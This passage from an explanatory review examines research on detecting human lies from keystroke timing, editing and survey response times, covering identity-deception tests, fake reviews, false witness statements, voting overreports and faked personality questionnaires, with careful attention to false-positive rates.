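When the researchers used only the control questions, which everyone answered truthfully, the classifiers did no better than chance. This supports the timing measures, because the differences appeared only when liars had to use the false identity, and the liars were therefore not simply slower typists. The same may not be true in conversation. In the spoken interviews of *Detecting lies in investigative interviews through the analysis of response latencies*, liars took longer than truth-tellers to answer even control questions (1.21 seconds against 0.82). That paper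 suggests that switching between lies and truths slowed them down.

### How much twenty people can show

The test group had 20 people, so each verdict changes the accuracy by five percentage points. The table shows exact 95% confidence intervals for some of the accuracies, calculated from the published counts and percentages.

| Result | Correct verdicts | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
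| One classifier with all five measures, new people | 19 of 20 | 95% | 75% to nearly 100% |
| One classifier without wrong answers, new people | 13 of 20 | 65% | 41% to 85% |
| One classifier with all five measures, online | 134 of 151 | 89% | 83% to 93% |

The classifier in the first row clearly beat guessing, but it could be wrong about one person in four. The interval in the second row includes 50%, so this small test can't show that timing beats guessing when wrong answers are left out. The cross-validation figure of 80% is better evidence that it does, but it is probably somewhat too high because the researchers chose the five measures for their strong relation to lying in the same 40 people.

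False positives are even harder to estimate, because only ten of the new people were honest. A classifier that cleared all ten could still have an actual false-positive rate of up to 31%. The published accounts also leave it unclear which people were misclassified. According to the text of Monaro's thesis, all the mistakes that the four classifiers made on the new people were missed liars, but the thesis's table of results, by its own definitions, implies that they were all honest people wrongly flagged. The discrepancy matters most when wrong answers are left out, because three of the classifiers then either flagged six of the ten honest people or missed six of the ten liars, depending on how one reads the table.

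The researchers also built a version that learned only from truth-tellers and flagged anyone who responded unusually. This is closer to what a real website could do, since it has many honest users to learn from and few confirmed liars. The version caught all ten liars in the test group but also flagged three of the ten honest people. If those rates held for 1,000 sign-ups of which 50 were false, the website would flag all 50 false sign-ups and 285 honest ones, so only about 15% of the flags would be correct. But three out of ten is a very rough estimate, and the true rate of false alarms could be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

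### The online test

The best evidence for the method comes from a second experiment, in which people recruited through a mailing list of students and alumni took the test online. The classifiers, trained on the original 40 students, correctly classified 86% to 91% of the 151 people in the final analysis. Their average age was 41, so the method does not seem limited to young students, although this group was also highly educated.

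The paper gives error rates averaged over liars and truth-tellers, from which the separate rates can be calculated. The classifiers wrongly flagged between 2 and 8 of the 65 honest people (3% to 12%) and missed between 12 and 15 of the 86 liars. If 5% of people were lying, about 60% of the best classifier's flags would be correct, compared with about a quarter of the worst classifier's. These results are much better than those of the version trained only on truth-tellers. However, the best classifier's false-positive rate is estimated from only two errors, and the true rate could be as high as 11%.

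These figures also leave out almost half of the people who took part. Of the 297 who started, the researchers excluded 146:

- 55 who did not answer every question
- 41 whose key releases the system failed to record
- 31 who used a phone or tablet
- 15 who took the test more than once
- 3 whose first language was not Italian
- 1 who clearly meant to sabotage the test

Monaro and colleagues note that many of these people had ignored the technical instructions, and suggest that they lacked motivation. Excluding them is reasonable in an experiment testing whether the effect exists, but a company would have to decide how to handle such people, because its customers also use phones and skip questions. The researchers left out the three non-native speakers because weaker Italian might have slowed their answers, and the same slowness could cause false positives among such users.

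In the 2020 key-press study, Monaro and colleagues similarly warn that a slow connection, or doing something else while answering, could lengthen response times and make an honest person look like a liar.

### Can a liar prepare?

Monaro and colleagues argue that their method is practical because it needs only a computer and a keyboard, works with typed answers as well as yes-or-no questions, and doesn't require the examiner to know the person's real identity. They also expect it to resist coaching better than ordinary reaction-time tests. They argue that liars can't decide to make fewer mistakes, because they are already doing their best, and couldn't easily control dozens of timing measures at once, particularly without knowing which ones the classifier uses. To support this, the researchers trained the classifiers on a different set of five measures and got almost the same accuracy.

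The alternative set is weaker support than it seems, because it also included wrong answers and the time before the first key press. A liar who had prepared to answer correctly and promptly would look more truthful on the strongest measures in both sets. At home, a liar could also look up the zodiac sign in another window and answer correctly, so the classifier would have to rely on timing. Monaro and colleagues did not test coaching in the typing experiment, and they accept that an unexpected question stops working once people expect it.

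Monaro tested coaching in the mouse version. Sixty liars learned how the lie detector worked and had five minutes to think of possible questions and search the internet for answers. Each then used one of three strategies: answering as fast as possible, moving the mouse in a straight line, or slowing down on the easy questions. The classifiers were still right about 80% of the time, compared with 90% to 95% in the original experiment. Answering fast worked best, reducing accuracy to between 72.5% and 77.5%. The researchers had retrained the classifiers on these same kinds of coached liars, so the result shows that coached liars still differ from honest people, but a system trained only on uncoached liars might catch fewer of them.

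The technique also requires a lie that implies other answers the examiner can check. A false date of birth implies a false age and often a false zodiac sign. The job applicant's "No, never" has no such implications, so the employer can't ask an unexpected question with a known right answer. Melis and colleagues likewise note that some subjects in interviews offer no suitable unexpected question. They add that real impostors often change only a few details. Someone who takes a year off their age but keeps their birthday can still give their own zodiac sign.

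### Other results from Padua and elsewhere

The Padua group's other typing studies mostly report lower accuracy. *Type Me the Truth! Detecting Deceitful Users via Keystroke Dynamics* (Monaro, Spolaor and colleagues, 2017) studied 190 people and separated true from false entries with over 75% accuracy for certain kinds of personal information. Typing differed even for names and email addresses, which liars can easily prepare. *The online identity detection via keyboard dynamics* (Monaro, Spolaor and colleagues, 2019) moved the test to a sign-up form. According to Monaro's thesis, people registered for a new chat service and then answered four unexpected questions to confirm their registration. Classifiers trained on 80 people were 85% accurate on 20 new ones.

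Cardaioli, Monaro and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Identity Deception in Online Context*, called the reliance on wrong answers a limit on practical use. They left wrong answers out, added measures that adjust for differences between people, and reached up to 92% accuracy. This is the group's strongest evidence that timing can identify liars without counting their mistakes. It suggests that the drop to 68% in the 2018 experiment came partly from the choice of measures or from the small test group. But 92% was the best result, and a company would need to know how well that particular classifier performs on new people.

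The highest accuracy, 98%, comes from the 2024 interview study by Melis and colleagues, which did not involve typing. Liars took an average of 5.90 seconds to start answering unexpected questions, while honest students took 1.72. The best classifier misclassified only one of 60 people, who was honest. It used wrong answers as well as response times, and wrong answers were again the most informative measure. The researchers tested the classifier only by cross-validation, not on a new group of people.

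Two other results from the same interviews are closer to what an investigator could expect. Accuracy was 74% for a single answer to an unexpected question. When Melis and colleagues replaced the raw figures with comparisons between each person's own answers, so that naturally slow speakers would not look like liars, accuracy fell from 98% to 83%. The raw figures may have worked so well because all the participants were students in their twenties. An investigator who interviews people of all ages would need the adjusted version.

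Researchers outside Padua do not appear to have repeated the 18-question experiment. The closest independent work comes from a group that includes Wilson and Jenkins, two professors at Brigham Young University in the United States. Their paper, *Are You, You?*, describes a system, developed over four experiments, that analyses how new users type into a platform's existing registration form. The system relies on the idea that people type familiar information differently. Wilson says in BYU News' *BYU professors can detect identity fraud by tracking computer keystrokes* that typing your own name should feel different from typing a stolen one. Biometric Update's *Researchers develop keystroke biometrics with 95.5% fraud detection accuracy* reports more than 1,000 participants.

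This work supports the general claim that typing can reveal whether people are entering their own details, and its sample is much larger than that of any Padua typing study. It does not replicate the unexpected-question technique, because the system uses only the form the platform already has. The 95.5% accuracy does not show how many honest customers a platform would flag. Both groups studied short factual entries, where a liar types a name or a date that someone else could type truthfully. A lie in a chat or a product review has no such fixed answer, and its length and wording also affect typing time.

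## Lies in chats, reviews and witness statements

Free text varies much more than a typed name or date. Two people describing the same dinner may write 30 words or 300, and one may plan the whole account first while the other works it out while writing. The topic and the writer's skill affect both length and planning, whether or not the account is true.

Researchers have therefore paid more attention to revision. Someone who invents a story has to keep it consistent, so they may revise it more often than someone who remembers a real event, though honest writers revise too. In *Keystroke Patterns as Prosody in Digital Writings*, Banerjee, Feng and colleagues (2014) compare pauses and edits in typing with hesitation in speech, and suggest that liars may revise to hide incoherence.

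### Lies told to a chatbot

The idea that online chat contains signs of lying is about twenty years old. *An empirical investigation of deception behavior in instant messaging* (Zhou, 2005) found that three kinds of verbal and three kinds of nonverbal behaviour distinguished deceivers in group chats.

In *Detecting deceptive chat-based communication using typing behavior and message cues* (2013), Derrick, Meservy and colleagues used a chatbot to interview students and collected 1,572 lies and 1,590 truthful answers. According to BYU's news release *Digital deception*, more than 100 students at two US universities answered 30 questions each. The researchers told them to lie in about half their answers.

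The lies took about 10% longer to write, even though they contained fewer words, and the students edited them more often. Length alone would have led to less editing, because a shorter message gives the writer fewer chances to make and correct mistakes.

A 10% delay is of little use for judging a single answer. If a truthful answer takes 20 seconds, a typical lie would take 22, and two honest students can easily differ by more than two seconds. Derrick and colleagues also found that the delay varied with the student's age, so the same cut-off would not work equally well for everyone.

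BYU opens its news release by telling readers that they should probably be suspicious of an awkward pause in a text conversation. But later in the release, two of the researchers, Meservy and Jenkins, warn against assuming that a slow reply is a lie. Someone waiting for a text has even less evidence than the chatbot did, because the other person may have put the phone down.

These students lied on instruction. In *Computer-Mediated Deception*, Ho, Hancock and colleagues instead used an online game designed to produce spontaneous lies. They found that response latency and wordiness were among the cues that revealed deceivers. Timing and length may therefore also matter when people lie without being told to, but the result does not show that liars edit more.

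### Fake reviews and insincere essays

Banerjee and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked each to write a truthful and a deceptive text on the same topic. For restaurants, participants wrote an honest review of a place they liked and a deceptive review of one they had never visited or had disliked. For gun control and gay marriage, they wrote one essay defending their real opinion and another defending the opposite. Each text had to be at least 100 words. Some participants wrote the truthful text first, and others started with the deceptive one.

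Afterwards, everyone copied out both of their texts. The researchers divided the time each person took to compose by the time the same person took to copy, to avoid mistaking slow typing for hesitation. They also measured editing by counting Delete and Backspace presses, arrow-key presses, and text selections with the mouse.

They then trained a classifier to separate truthful from deceptive texts, first using only the words, then adding six timing measures, and finally adding the three edit counts. The table gives its accuracy when it used both texts from each pair.

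| Texts | Words alone | Words and timing | Words, timing and edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 73.9% | 74.3% | 74.6% |
| Gun control, support | 86.5% | 86.8% | 88.0% |
| Gun control, oppose | 88.5% | 89.8% | 90.8% |
| Gay marriage, support | 92.5% | 93.8% | 94.3% |
| Gay marriage, oppose | 84.5% | 85.0% | 85.3% |

The keystroke measures raised accuracy by 1.4 percentage points on average, and about half of that came from the edit counts. The researchers repeated the analysis with only the first text each person wrote, in case writing one text had influenced the next. In this second analysis, the total gain ranged from zero to 3.5 points, and adding the edit counts slightly lowered accuracy for both sets of essays on gay marriage. The edit counts might have contributed more if the researchers had added them before the timing measures, since revising also takes time. Still, a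 website that already had the text would have learned little from the keystrokes.

A website also could not assume that the words alone would work this well elsewhere. Tomas, Dodier and Demarchi (2022), in *Computational Measures of Deceptive Language*, reviewed programs that look for deception in a person's choice of words and style, and concluded that current methods are not ready for practical use.

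Whether liars edited more or less also depended on the topic. They took longer and edited more in restaurant reviews, but finished sooner and edited less in the essays. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a fake review requires invented facts, whereas most people have already heard the arguments against their own view of gun control. They also suggest that the honest essayists typed more slowly because they took more care when giving their real opinions. The writers' own reports support the idea that lying isn't always harder. Of 196 people asked which text was easier to write, 152 chose the truthful one, but 40 chose the deceptive one.

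Two features of the design make the editing result harder to interpret. The edit counts are totals, so a longer text would usually have more edits even if the writer revised at the same rate. The fake reviews also mixed two kinds of lie, because someone who had disliked a restaurant could describe a real meal and lie only about their opinion of it.

### False witness statements

A restaurant review comes with no typing baseline unless the writer also copies it out, as these participants did. In *Keyboard dynamics discrepancies between baseline and deceptive eyewitness narratives* (Tomas, Tsimperidis and colleagues, 2021), participants completed a baseline typing task and then typed an eyewitness account. The liars had read about a crime and wrote as if they had seen it.

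Relative to their baselines, liars typed more slowly than truthful participants but finished sooner, so they must have pressed fewer keys. Some participants also wrote under an auditory load, which was meant to make lying harder. The load increased keystrokes and writing time, but a classifier recognised deceptive accounts better without it. The pooled reaction-time studies also gave little support to the idea that extra mental load exposes liars.

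A similar experiment in South Korea shows the individual measures more clearly. In *거짓말은 손가락도 멈추게 한다* ("Lying makes even the fingers stop"; 정 and 최, 2022), 38 people first typed an account of their own day. They then watched a two-minute film in which a man quarrels with a woman and later wipes up blood and washes a knife. After five minutes of arithmetic, they learned that the woman was missing and that the police wanted a statement.

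Twenty-two people honestly described what they had seen. The other 16 had to write as though nothing had happened between the couple. One of them wrote that the pair had eaten lunch, watched a film and played a game, and that the girlfriend had gone home in a sulk after losing.

| Average | Honest, own day | Honest, statement | Liars, own day | Liars, statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key presses per second | 5.06 | 4.99 | 5.19 | 4.48 |
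| Length of a pause | 1.54 s | 1.55 s | 1.46 s | 1.89 s |
| Time to first key press | 2.89 s | 2.74 s | 1.97 s | 5.03 s |

A pause means at least half a second without a key press. All three measures changed reliably for the liars and hardly at all for the honest witnesses. The honest witnesses also switched between recalling their own day and recalling a film, but did not slow down, so the change of task is a weak alternative explanation. Surprise is a better one for the long wait before the first key press, because the liars had only just learned they would have to lie. 정 and 최 acknowledge that this may have contributed.

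When the researchers compared only the witness statements, without the baseline, liars and honest people did not differ reliably on any of the three measures, although the difference in time to the first key press was close to reliable. Even with the baseline, a rule that flagged everyone who typed more slowly than in their own baseline would make many mistakes. If changes in typing speed follow a bell curve, the published effect sizes imply that this rule would flag about 77% of the liars and about 53% of the honest witnesses.

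The researchers had also expected liars to press the deletion keys more often, but found no reliable difference. The experiment was too small to rule one out. The published statistics imply that the groups' changes from baseline differed by about 22 deletions, with a margin of error of about 44.

### Which cues recur

The table compares total time and amount of editing across the four studies. It compares the witness statements with each person's baseline.

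| Type of text | Time taken by liars | Editing by liars |
|---|---|---|
| Chat answers (Derrick and colleagues) | About 10% longer | More |
| Restaurant reviews (Banerjee and colleagues) | Longer | More |
| Opinion essays (Banerjee and colleagues) | Shorter | Less |
| Witness statements (Tomas and colleagues) | Shorter | No reliable difference in deletions |
| Witness statements (정 and 최) | No reliable difference | No reliable difference in deletions |

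No editing pattern holds across all of these studies. Liars edited more in the chats and the restaurant reviews, which fits the idea that inventing facts leads to more revision. But liars in the Korean study also had to invent events on the spot, and they did not delete reliably more than truth-tellers.

Hesitation is a somewhat more reliable sign of lying. In both witness experiments, liars typed more slowly relative to a baseline. Liars also waited longer before the first key press in the Korean experiment and in the Padua experiments on false identities. But the honest essay writers typed more slowly than the dishonest ones, so slow typing is not a general sign of lying.

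The evidence on length is also inconsistent. Lies were shorter than truths in the chat study, and apparently in the witness experiment by Tomas and colleagues. In the Korean experiment, which required at least 100 characters per statement, length did not differ reliably between lies and truths. 정 and 최 suggest that the liars in the earlier experiment, which had no minimum, may have briefly noted what they remembered and stopped. A website's minimum word count could therefore remove the cue.

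Other research has found no firm rule about length either. *What Words Do We Use to Lie?* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier work in which people used more words in deceptive text messages, and describes the field's findings as contradictory. *Markers of Deception in Italian Speech* cites a meta-analysis of 41 studies of spoken lies in which neither word count nor message duration was a reliable cue.

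### Why people delete

Honest writers edit their text for different reasons, and a count of deletions does not distinguish these edits from a liar's change of story. A customer may correct the spelling of "recieved". A diner may change "The soup was disgusting" to "The soup wasn't to my taste" to spare the cook's feelings. A witness who typed "a black car" may remember that it was getting dark and write "a dark car" instead, which makes the statement more accurate.

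*Beyond Words* (2025), which describes a chatbot that imitates human typing, orders such edits by size, from fixing a typo to adjusting a term or adding a clarifying sentence. A writer can make any of these edits without intending to deceive.

Saving the deleted words would help an analyst tell spelling corrections from changes of content, but would not show which version was true. The diner may have deleted a franker sentence and the witness a less accurate one, so an analyst who always treated the deleted version as the truth would mistake careful witnesses for liars.

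The count also depends on how a person edits. The job applicant who typed "Only once" could delete it with nine presses of the backspace key, or select it with the mouse and press the key once. 정 and 최 counted presses of the deletion keys, while Derrick and colleagues counted how often a student edited a message. *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (2024), which covers the analysis of exam essays, lists word edits and typing corrections as separate measures.

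Such choices can change the result. *Online Behavioral Digital Phenotyping for Depression*, a review, reports that findings about the backspace key depended on how researchers defined the measure. One study found no reliable difference in average backspace rate between people with mood disorders and healthy people, but depression scores differed between groups defined by their pattern of backspace use. Differing definitions may also explain some of the disagreement about liars, so a fair replication would need to use the original study's definition, kind of text and baseline.

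### Does lying make typing less regular?

Grimes, Jenkins and Valacich proposed a model in which lying adds to mental effort and emotional arousal, which disturb a person's normal typing rhythm. Under this model, the timing of a liar's keystrokes should be more variable than usual, even if the liar doesn't delete more.

Variability is different from slowness. Four gaps of 200 milliseconds have the same average as two of 100 and two of 300, but the second set is much more variable. Someone typing steadily at 250 milliseconds per gap would be slower than in the first set but no more variable.

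The best-supported link is between mental effort and typing. *LLM-Assisted Cheating Detection in Korean Language via Keystrokes* (2025) cites several studies in which the mental demands of a task changed people's keystroke patterns. Kim, Valacich and colleagues (2023) found in *Typing Fast versus Typing Slow* that the same people typed more slowly when a simple task required more thought. Neither source shows that lying makes typing less regular, and anything else that demands effort could also change how people type.

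There is little direct evidence from liars. Later researchers could not robustly confirm Luria's early reports of more variable response times, and the Padua group found no reliable differences in hold times or in the gaps between keys. In the Korean experiment, the standard deviation of the liars' times to the first key press rose from 1.39 seconds in the baseline to 3.97 in the false statement, while the honest group's fell from 3.19 to 2.58. These figures measure how much people in each group differed from one another. The model concerns irregularity within one person's typing, so the liars' increase is not direct evidence for it, although it appears to fit.

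A liar who tries to seem calm and honest might type more evenly than usual, which could also work against the prediction. *Unobtrusive deception detection* lists behavioural control, along with arousal, negative emotion and mental effort, among the processes that theories of deception associate with lying. In the University of Houston's *Making Deceptive Moves*, Grimes describes the result of related research on mouse movements as "a score of suspicion" that might prompt further investigation, not a definitive measure of deception.

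In free text, a single long pause can also dominate a measure of variability. If a person leaves exactly 0.2 seconds between keys 200 times, the standard deviation is zero. One additional pause of 17 seconds, perhaps to reread the question, raises it to about 1.2 seconds. An analyst could exclude long pauses, but longer pauses were one of the few signs that distinguished the Korean liars from their own baseline.

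## Survey answers about voting, abortion and other sensitive subjects

In most of the typing experiments, researchers told people to lie, whereas survey respondents decide for themselves whether to answer truthfully. Researchers can rarely check survey answers, but in the United States official records show whether a person voted (though not for whom). Researchers can therefore look for overreports, the political science term for false claims to have voted.

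### Claims checked against voting records

Cuevas-Molina (2023), in *Response Latencies as Evidence of Social Desirability Bias in Voter Turnout Overreports*, compared response times with voting records for respondents to the 2020 Cooperative Election Study, a large online survey of Americans. Respondents who said they had voted but had no record of voting took longer on average to answer the turnout question than those with a recorded vote. She interprets this as evidence of social desirability bias: nonvoters know that citizens are supposed to vote, and need extra time to replace the true answer with a more respectable one. Most earlier studies had assumed this explanation without testing it, though Cuevas-Molina had run a similar test on the 2012 and 2014 surveys.

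Nobody instructed these respondents to lie, so the result is closer to everyday dishonesty than most laboratory findings are. But overreporters may differ from voters in more than honesty. Andreadis (2021), in *Web Survey Response Times*, cites research in which people with less education, or less interest in a survey's topic, took longer to answer. Nonvoters tend to be less interested in politics, so they might be slower on any political question. An analyst could check this by comparing each person's time on the voting question with their time on other political questions.

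Cuevas-Molina also examined the role of faulty memory, another possible cause. Someone who votes in most elections may search for a memory of this one, find nothing definite and conclude that they must have voted. Their answer is slow and false, but it isn't a lie. Lying and uncertain memory are both expected to slow an answer, so a long response time can't show which one produced it.

Experiments that vary the question give some evidence that people deliberately misreport voting. In one national survey, fewer people overreported when told that researchers would check their answers against public records. A person who sincerely misremembered would have less reason to change their answer, although the warning may also have made people search their memories harder. In a national telephone survey, claimed turnout fell when respondents could answer without revealing to the interviewer whether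 they had voted. The same technique made no significant difference in eight internet surveys. The Cooperative Election Study is also an internet survey, so the wish to impress an interviewer may explain fewer of its overreports.

Official voting records are also imperfect evidence of who voted. Researchers have to match each respondent to the right person on an official list, and a truthful voter whose record they can't find may look like an overreporter. *Measuring Voter Registration and Turnout in Surveys* examines whether official records are more accurate than people's own reports. Ansolabehere and Hersh (2012) defend the records in *Validation*. They found that the same types of people misreported in a 2008 survey as in three election studies from the 1980s, even though the survey methods and ways of checking differed, and they argue that faulty records can't explain this pattern. If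 a few of Cuevas-Molina's overreporters had actually voted, and answered as quickly as other voters, the true difference in response time would be larger than the one she measured.

### Why a flattering answer might be slow or fast

Sociologists have proposed two explanations of social desirability bias, which make opposite predictions about response times. The first is deliberate editing, in which a person recalls the true answer, considers how it will look and replaces it with a more flattering one. The extra steps should make flattering answers slow. The second is automatic self-flattery, in which a clear social norm brings the approved answer to mind before the person has thought about the truth. A flattering answer should then be fast, and the person may sincerely believe it.

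Andersen and Mayerl (2019), in *Responding to Socially Desirable and Undesirable Topics*, trace the two accounts to the German sociologists Volker Stocké and Hartmut Esser. Stocké's version of deliberate editing has a simple formula:

motive to give a flattering answer = need for approval × strength of the norm × lack of privacy

Because the formula multiplies the three quantities, the motive disappears if any of them is zero. Someone who doesn't care about approval has no reason to edit their answer, and neither does someone answering a question that no norm covers. Andersen and Mayerl doubt that a lack of privacy is necessary, because people may also want to look good to themselves. They give the example of a trainee teacher who believes that good teachers are funny but realises that he or she isn't.

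Esser also multiplies the need for approval by the strength of the norm, but uses the result as a measure of how readily the approved answer comes to mind. For the same person and question, Stocké therefore predicts a slow answer and Esser a fast one.

Experiments support both predictions. Bell and Bishai cite several in which people answered significantly more slowly when the instructions increased the pressure to look good. In another, people told to pose as a certain type of person answered a personality test faster than people answering for themselves. The instructions may explain the difference, since someone playing a role can ignore their true answer, while someone under pressure to look good may still start with the true answer and then edit it.

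### Fast boasts and slow denials

Andersen and Mayerl tested the theories on trainee biology and chemistry teachers in Germany. The trainees used a tablet to rate themselves on 30 statements, including one about enjoying time with teenagers and another about feeling insecure when speaking to a group. They also answered two questions that measured their need for approval. A separate group of 77 students rated how desirable society considers each trait, from −4 to +4. The final analysis covered 6,693 answers from 244 trainees, who took 4.6 seconds per statement on average.

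Both theories were partly right. Among trainees with a strong need for approval, fast answers were more flattering for desirable traits, and slow answers were more flattering for undesirable ones. The table, based on the published coefficients, shows how much a trainee's self-rating changed on a seven-point scale with each extra second they took to answer. A positive number means a more flattering answer.

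| Trait | Strong need for approval | Weak or moderate need for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Highly desirable (+2) | −0.12 | −0.06 |
| Highly undesirable (−4) | +0.09 | −0.03 |

These effects are small. Even for highly desirable traits, an answer that took two seconds longer than expected was only about a quarter of a point less flattering, while individual answers typically differed from the model's prediction by about 1.3 points. An analyst would therefore learn almost nothing from the speed of one answer. The analyst would also need to know the person's need for approval and the desirability of the trait to tell whether a fast or a slow answer was suspicious.

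The study also had no ground truth. Andersen and Mayerl assumed that more positive self-ratings were at least partly exaggerated. To check this, they asked instructors at the teacher-training colleges to rate the trainees and treated lower instructor ratings as evidence of exaggeration, but they had too few of these ratings to include in the main analysis. A trainee who enjoys teenagers' company would also say so quickly, so a fast positive answer may be confident and honest. Andersen and Mayerl add that the causation could run the other way, because taking more time could make people more sensitive to how desirable a trait is.

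Both theories also rely on response speed to distinguish automatic answers from considered ones. *Response Latency Measurement in Surveys*, which uses the same approach to detect people who agree with statements regardless of content, calls response times a rather coarse way of looking into respondents' minds.

In 319 recorded telephone interviews, iPhone users answered sensitive questions faster than other questions, particularly when the interviewer was a person instead of an automated system. If sensitive questions generally made people pause to edit their answers, those answers should have been slower.

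In the same interviews, the form of the question also mattered. People gave unflattering answers faster than flattering ones when they chose from categories or a scale, but more slowly when they had to give a number. The slower answers may be due to counting. Some of the questions were about sexual partners, and a person who has had many needs longer to work out an honest total than a person who has had one.

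### The abortion survey

Bell and Bishai studied a strongly stigmatised behaviour in a survey of 6,035 women aged 15 to 49 in the Indian state of Rajasthan. Interviewers visited the women at home and used a list experiment, a technique meant to let people answer truthfully without revealing whether they have engaged in the behaviour themselves.

Each woman heard a list of four health experiences, such as having a caesarean section, and said how many she had had, but not which ones. She then heard a different list of four with a fifth item added, "Had an abortion". Half the women heard the abortion item in one list and half heard it in the other, so that differences between the lists would cancel out. Researchers can estimate how common abortion is by subtracting the average count without the abortion item from the average count with it. For example, averages of 2.000 without it and 2.018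 with it would mean that about 1.8% of the women had had an abortion. Later in the survey, the interviewers also asked about abortion directly.

The interviewers' phones recorded how long each question stayed on the screen. This included the time the interviewer took to read it aloud.

| Answer to the later direct question | List without abortion | List with abortion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported an abortion | 40.8 s | 45.1 s | +4.3 s |
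| Did not report one | 26.5 s | 22.9 s | −3.6 s |

Most women were faster on the second list, probably because they had practised on the first, but women who later reported an abortion were slower. After adjusting for characteristics of the women and interviewers, Bell and Bishai estimated that the two groups' changes in time differed by 5.11 seconds. The 95% confidence interval was 0.21 to 10.00, so the delay could be substantial or close to zero.

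The table also shows why a baseline matters. The groups differed by about 22 seconds on the list that mentioned abortion, but they differed by 14 seconds on the list that did not, so most of the gap can't be a reaction to the word.

Bell and Bishai suggest that women who had had an abortion hesitated because they were deciding whether to include it, or because the question brought back painful feelings. A simpler possibility is that these women had one more experience to count, which takes time even for someone who feels no shame and intends to answer truthfully.

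Whatever the cause, slowness did not identify the women who were hiding an abortion. Every woman in the slower group later told the interviewer about her abortion when asked directly, so any women who concealed one on that question were in the faster group. Bell and Bishai believe there were probably many of them. The list experiment gave an estimate of only 1.8%, while 3.5% of women reported an abortion directly, so some women in the slower group may have left their abortion out of their count on the list. The response times do not show which women did so.

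### Finding careless answers and confusing questions

Survey researchers have had more success using response times to find people who did not read the question. They don't need to infer a motive for this, because reading takes a minimum amount of time. Andreadis calculates that minimum from the length of the text. He assumes that nobody can understand a question while reading faster than about 525 words a minute, a speed at which readers only scan for particular words. At 4.5 letters per English word, this is about 40 characters a second. He then adds 1.4 seconds for choosing and clicking an answer:

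minimum time in seconds = 1.4 + (number of characters ÷ 40)

A question of 120 characters should therefore take at least 4.4 seconds. Andreadis allows 1.4 seconds for each sub-question in a grid, so a grid of the same length with five sub-questions should take at least 10 seconds.

Another widely used rule allows 0.3 seconds per word and adds no time for answering. It would require about 8 seconds for the same 120-character question. When Andreadis applied this rule to a survey of students at his university in Greece, it flagged almost eight in ten of them at least once. He considers this far too many and blames the slow reading speed the rule assumes.

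Flagging people for a single fast answer also makes errors accumulate. If a rule wrongly flags 2.7% of careful answers and the errors are independent, about four in five careful people would receive at least one flag over 60 questions. Andreadis observes that careless people tend to rush through most of a survey, so a pattern of very fast answers is better evidence than one. His formula can also wrongly flag attentive people, because 1.4 seconds comes from the low end of the average times in an earlier study, and some attentive people will be faster than average. Flagging very fast answers does have some independent support, because people below such thresholds in his earlier work appeared to answer at random.

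Andreadis attributes extremely long response times to interruptions, such as a phone call or an incoming email, and finds that they usually occur at random across respondents and questions. He recommends keeping the answer and treating only the time as missing. A lie detector that flagged long pauses would also flag respondents who had been interrupted.

When many people are slow to answer the same question, the cause is probably the question itself. Andreadis cites an experiment in which people took longer to answer badly worded questions, such as those that ask two things at once, than nearly identical questions without the flaw. Shi, Feng and Luo (2018), in *Improving surveys with paradata*, found a similar problem in a large Chinese household survey. Interviewers and respondents together spent an average of 18 seconds on questions about intimate subjects such as sex and contraception,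 but 39 seconds on questions about migration. Respondents often had to ask what counted as migration. The first migration question took 63 seconds, and later ones took 30 and 24 seconds, after the interviewer had explained the term.

Response times also varied greatly among the intimate questions. A question about the respondent's sex life took only 4 seconds, while one about changes in marital status took 35. Shi and colleagues suggest that more intimate questions take longer to answer, but remembering dates may explain more of the delay than embarrassment does.

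Changed answers similarly tell researchers more about questions than about people. Kunz and Hadler link them to guessing and confusion, among other causes. If many respondents change their answer to one question, a researcher has good reason to test its wording. But a single respondent who changes "No" to "Yes" on a question about voting may have clicked the wrong button, remembered posting a ballot or decided to hide that they didn't vote. Researchers could use voting records to check whether people who make that change are more likely to have falsely claimed to vote than people who answer "Yes" straight away. Even then, a false final answer might be an honest mistake rather than a lie.

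### Faking a personality test

Employers often ask job applicants to fill in personality questionnaires, and many applicants exaggerate. *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* (Seitz and Ulitzsch, 2026) cites a review estimating that about 30% fake, give or take ten percentage points. *Detecting faking-good response style in personality questionnaires with four choice alternatives* cites a survey in which up to 63% admitted to it. Psychologists suggested in the 1970s that response times could reveal faking, but *Could Time Detect a Faking-Good Attitude?* (Roma and colleagues, 2018) reports that the findings have been mixed.

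One explanation for the mixed findings is that whether faking speeds up or slows down a response depends on the answer. According to the congruence model, which the psychologist Ronald Holden and colleagues developed, fakers answer faster when the answer fits their image of the person they are pretending to be, and slower when it doesn't. An applicant posing as outgoing would quickly agree with "I enjoy parties" but take longer to admit to shyness. Fakers may still give a few unflattering answers, perhaps because a perfect score would look suspicious.

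In *Challenging response latencies in faking detection*, Röhner and Holden (2021) tested the model on short questionnaires, without warning people that faking might be detectable. They reanalysed data from 255 people who had completed a 12-item extraversion scale and 146 who had completed a 16-item scale of how much they enjoy thinking. Everyone first answered honestly. The second time, some people imagined that they badly wanted a job and faked high scores, others imagined a job they didn't want and faked low scores, and the rest answered honestly again.

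Röhner and Holden adjusted the response times for each person's usual speed and for how long each item normally takes. People faking high extraversion were slower to give answers inconsistent with high extraversion, as the model predicts. The other three faking conditions (low extraversion, and high or low enjoyment of thinking) showed no significant effect.

The method also can't assess the most thorough fakers, because it needs both high and low answers from each person. Only 20 of the 76 people who faked high extraversion gave both. The timing analysis left out the other 56, so an employer relying on it could miss applicants who faked every answer.

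Seitz and Ulitzsch's more flexible model uses each answer and its response time to estimate the probability that the applicant responded honestly, adjusted an honest answer or simply described an ideal applicant. Each question has a typical response time under each strategy, which the model adjusts for the applicant's general speed. These times can overlap, so the model doesn't use a fixed cut-off to classify an answer as fake.

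Seitz and Ulitzsch applied the model to 1,824 people in a job application setting. They assumed in the model that adjusting an honest answer takes longer than giving one, but left open whether describing an ideal applicant is faster or slower than answering honestly. The results can therefore help answer the second question, but they can't provide independent evidence that adjusting an answer slows people down.

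Average differences are too small for a simple cut-off to work. A meta-analysis cited by Röhner and Holden found an effect size (*d*) of 0.20 between honest answering and faking a good impression. If that is the difference between people who fake and other people who answer honestly, the best cut-off would be right about 54% of the time. Among 1,000 applicants of whom 300 faked, an employer using it would flag 162 fakers and 322 honest people. About 33% of the flags would be correct, compared with 30% if the employer picked applicants at random.

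### Correcting an estimate and judging a respondent

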